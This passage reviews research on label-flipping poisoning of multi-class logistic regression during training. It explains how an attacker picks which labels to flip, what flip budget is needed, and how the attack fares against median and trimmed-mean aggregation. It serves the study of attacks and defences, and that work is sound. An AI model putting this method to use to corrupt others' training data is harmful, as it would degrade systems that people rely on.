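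El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi derived their rule for logistic regression with several classes. Giving an example the label c subtracts its features from the part of the gradient that belongs to class c. The most harmful label is the class whose part of the clean gradient has the largest dot product with the features, because the subtraction then cancels the most. The attacker computes the gain from relabeling each example they control and flips the labels with the largest gains until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this is optimal for a single step under plain averaging, but it may not be optimal over a whole training run.

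They report that flipping 5% of the labels can lower accuracy or make training unstable, and that flips chosen by the attack do much more damage than random ones. An attacker can reach 5% by controlling a tenth of the examples and flipping half of their labels, or by controlling half and flipping a tenth. An attacker with access to more examples can do more damage with the same number of flips. The attack also worked against two robust averaging rules, the median and the trimmed mean, where it nearly matched the gradient version of Little is Enough.

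Label flipping barely harmed the neural networks in Lu and colleagues' tests, but their attacker set the false labels only once. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker sees the model's weights and gradients in every round, so their result doesn't show how mislabeling 5% of a dataset collected before training would affect a model.
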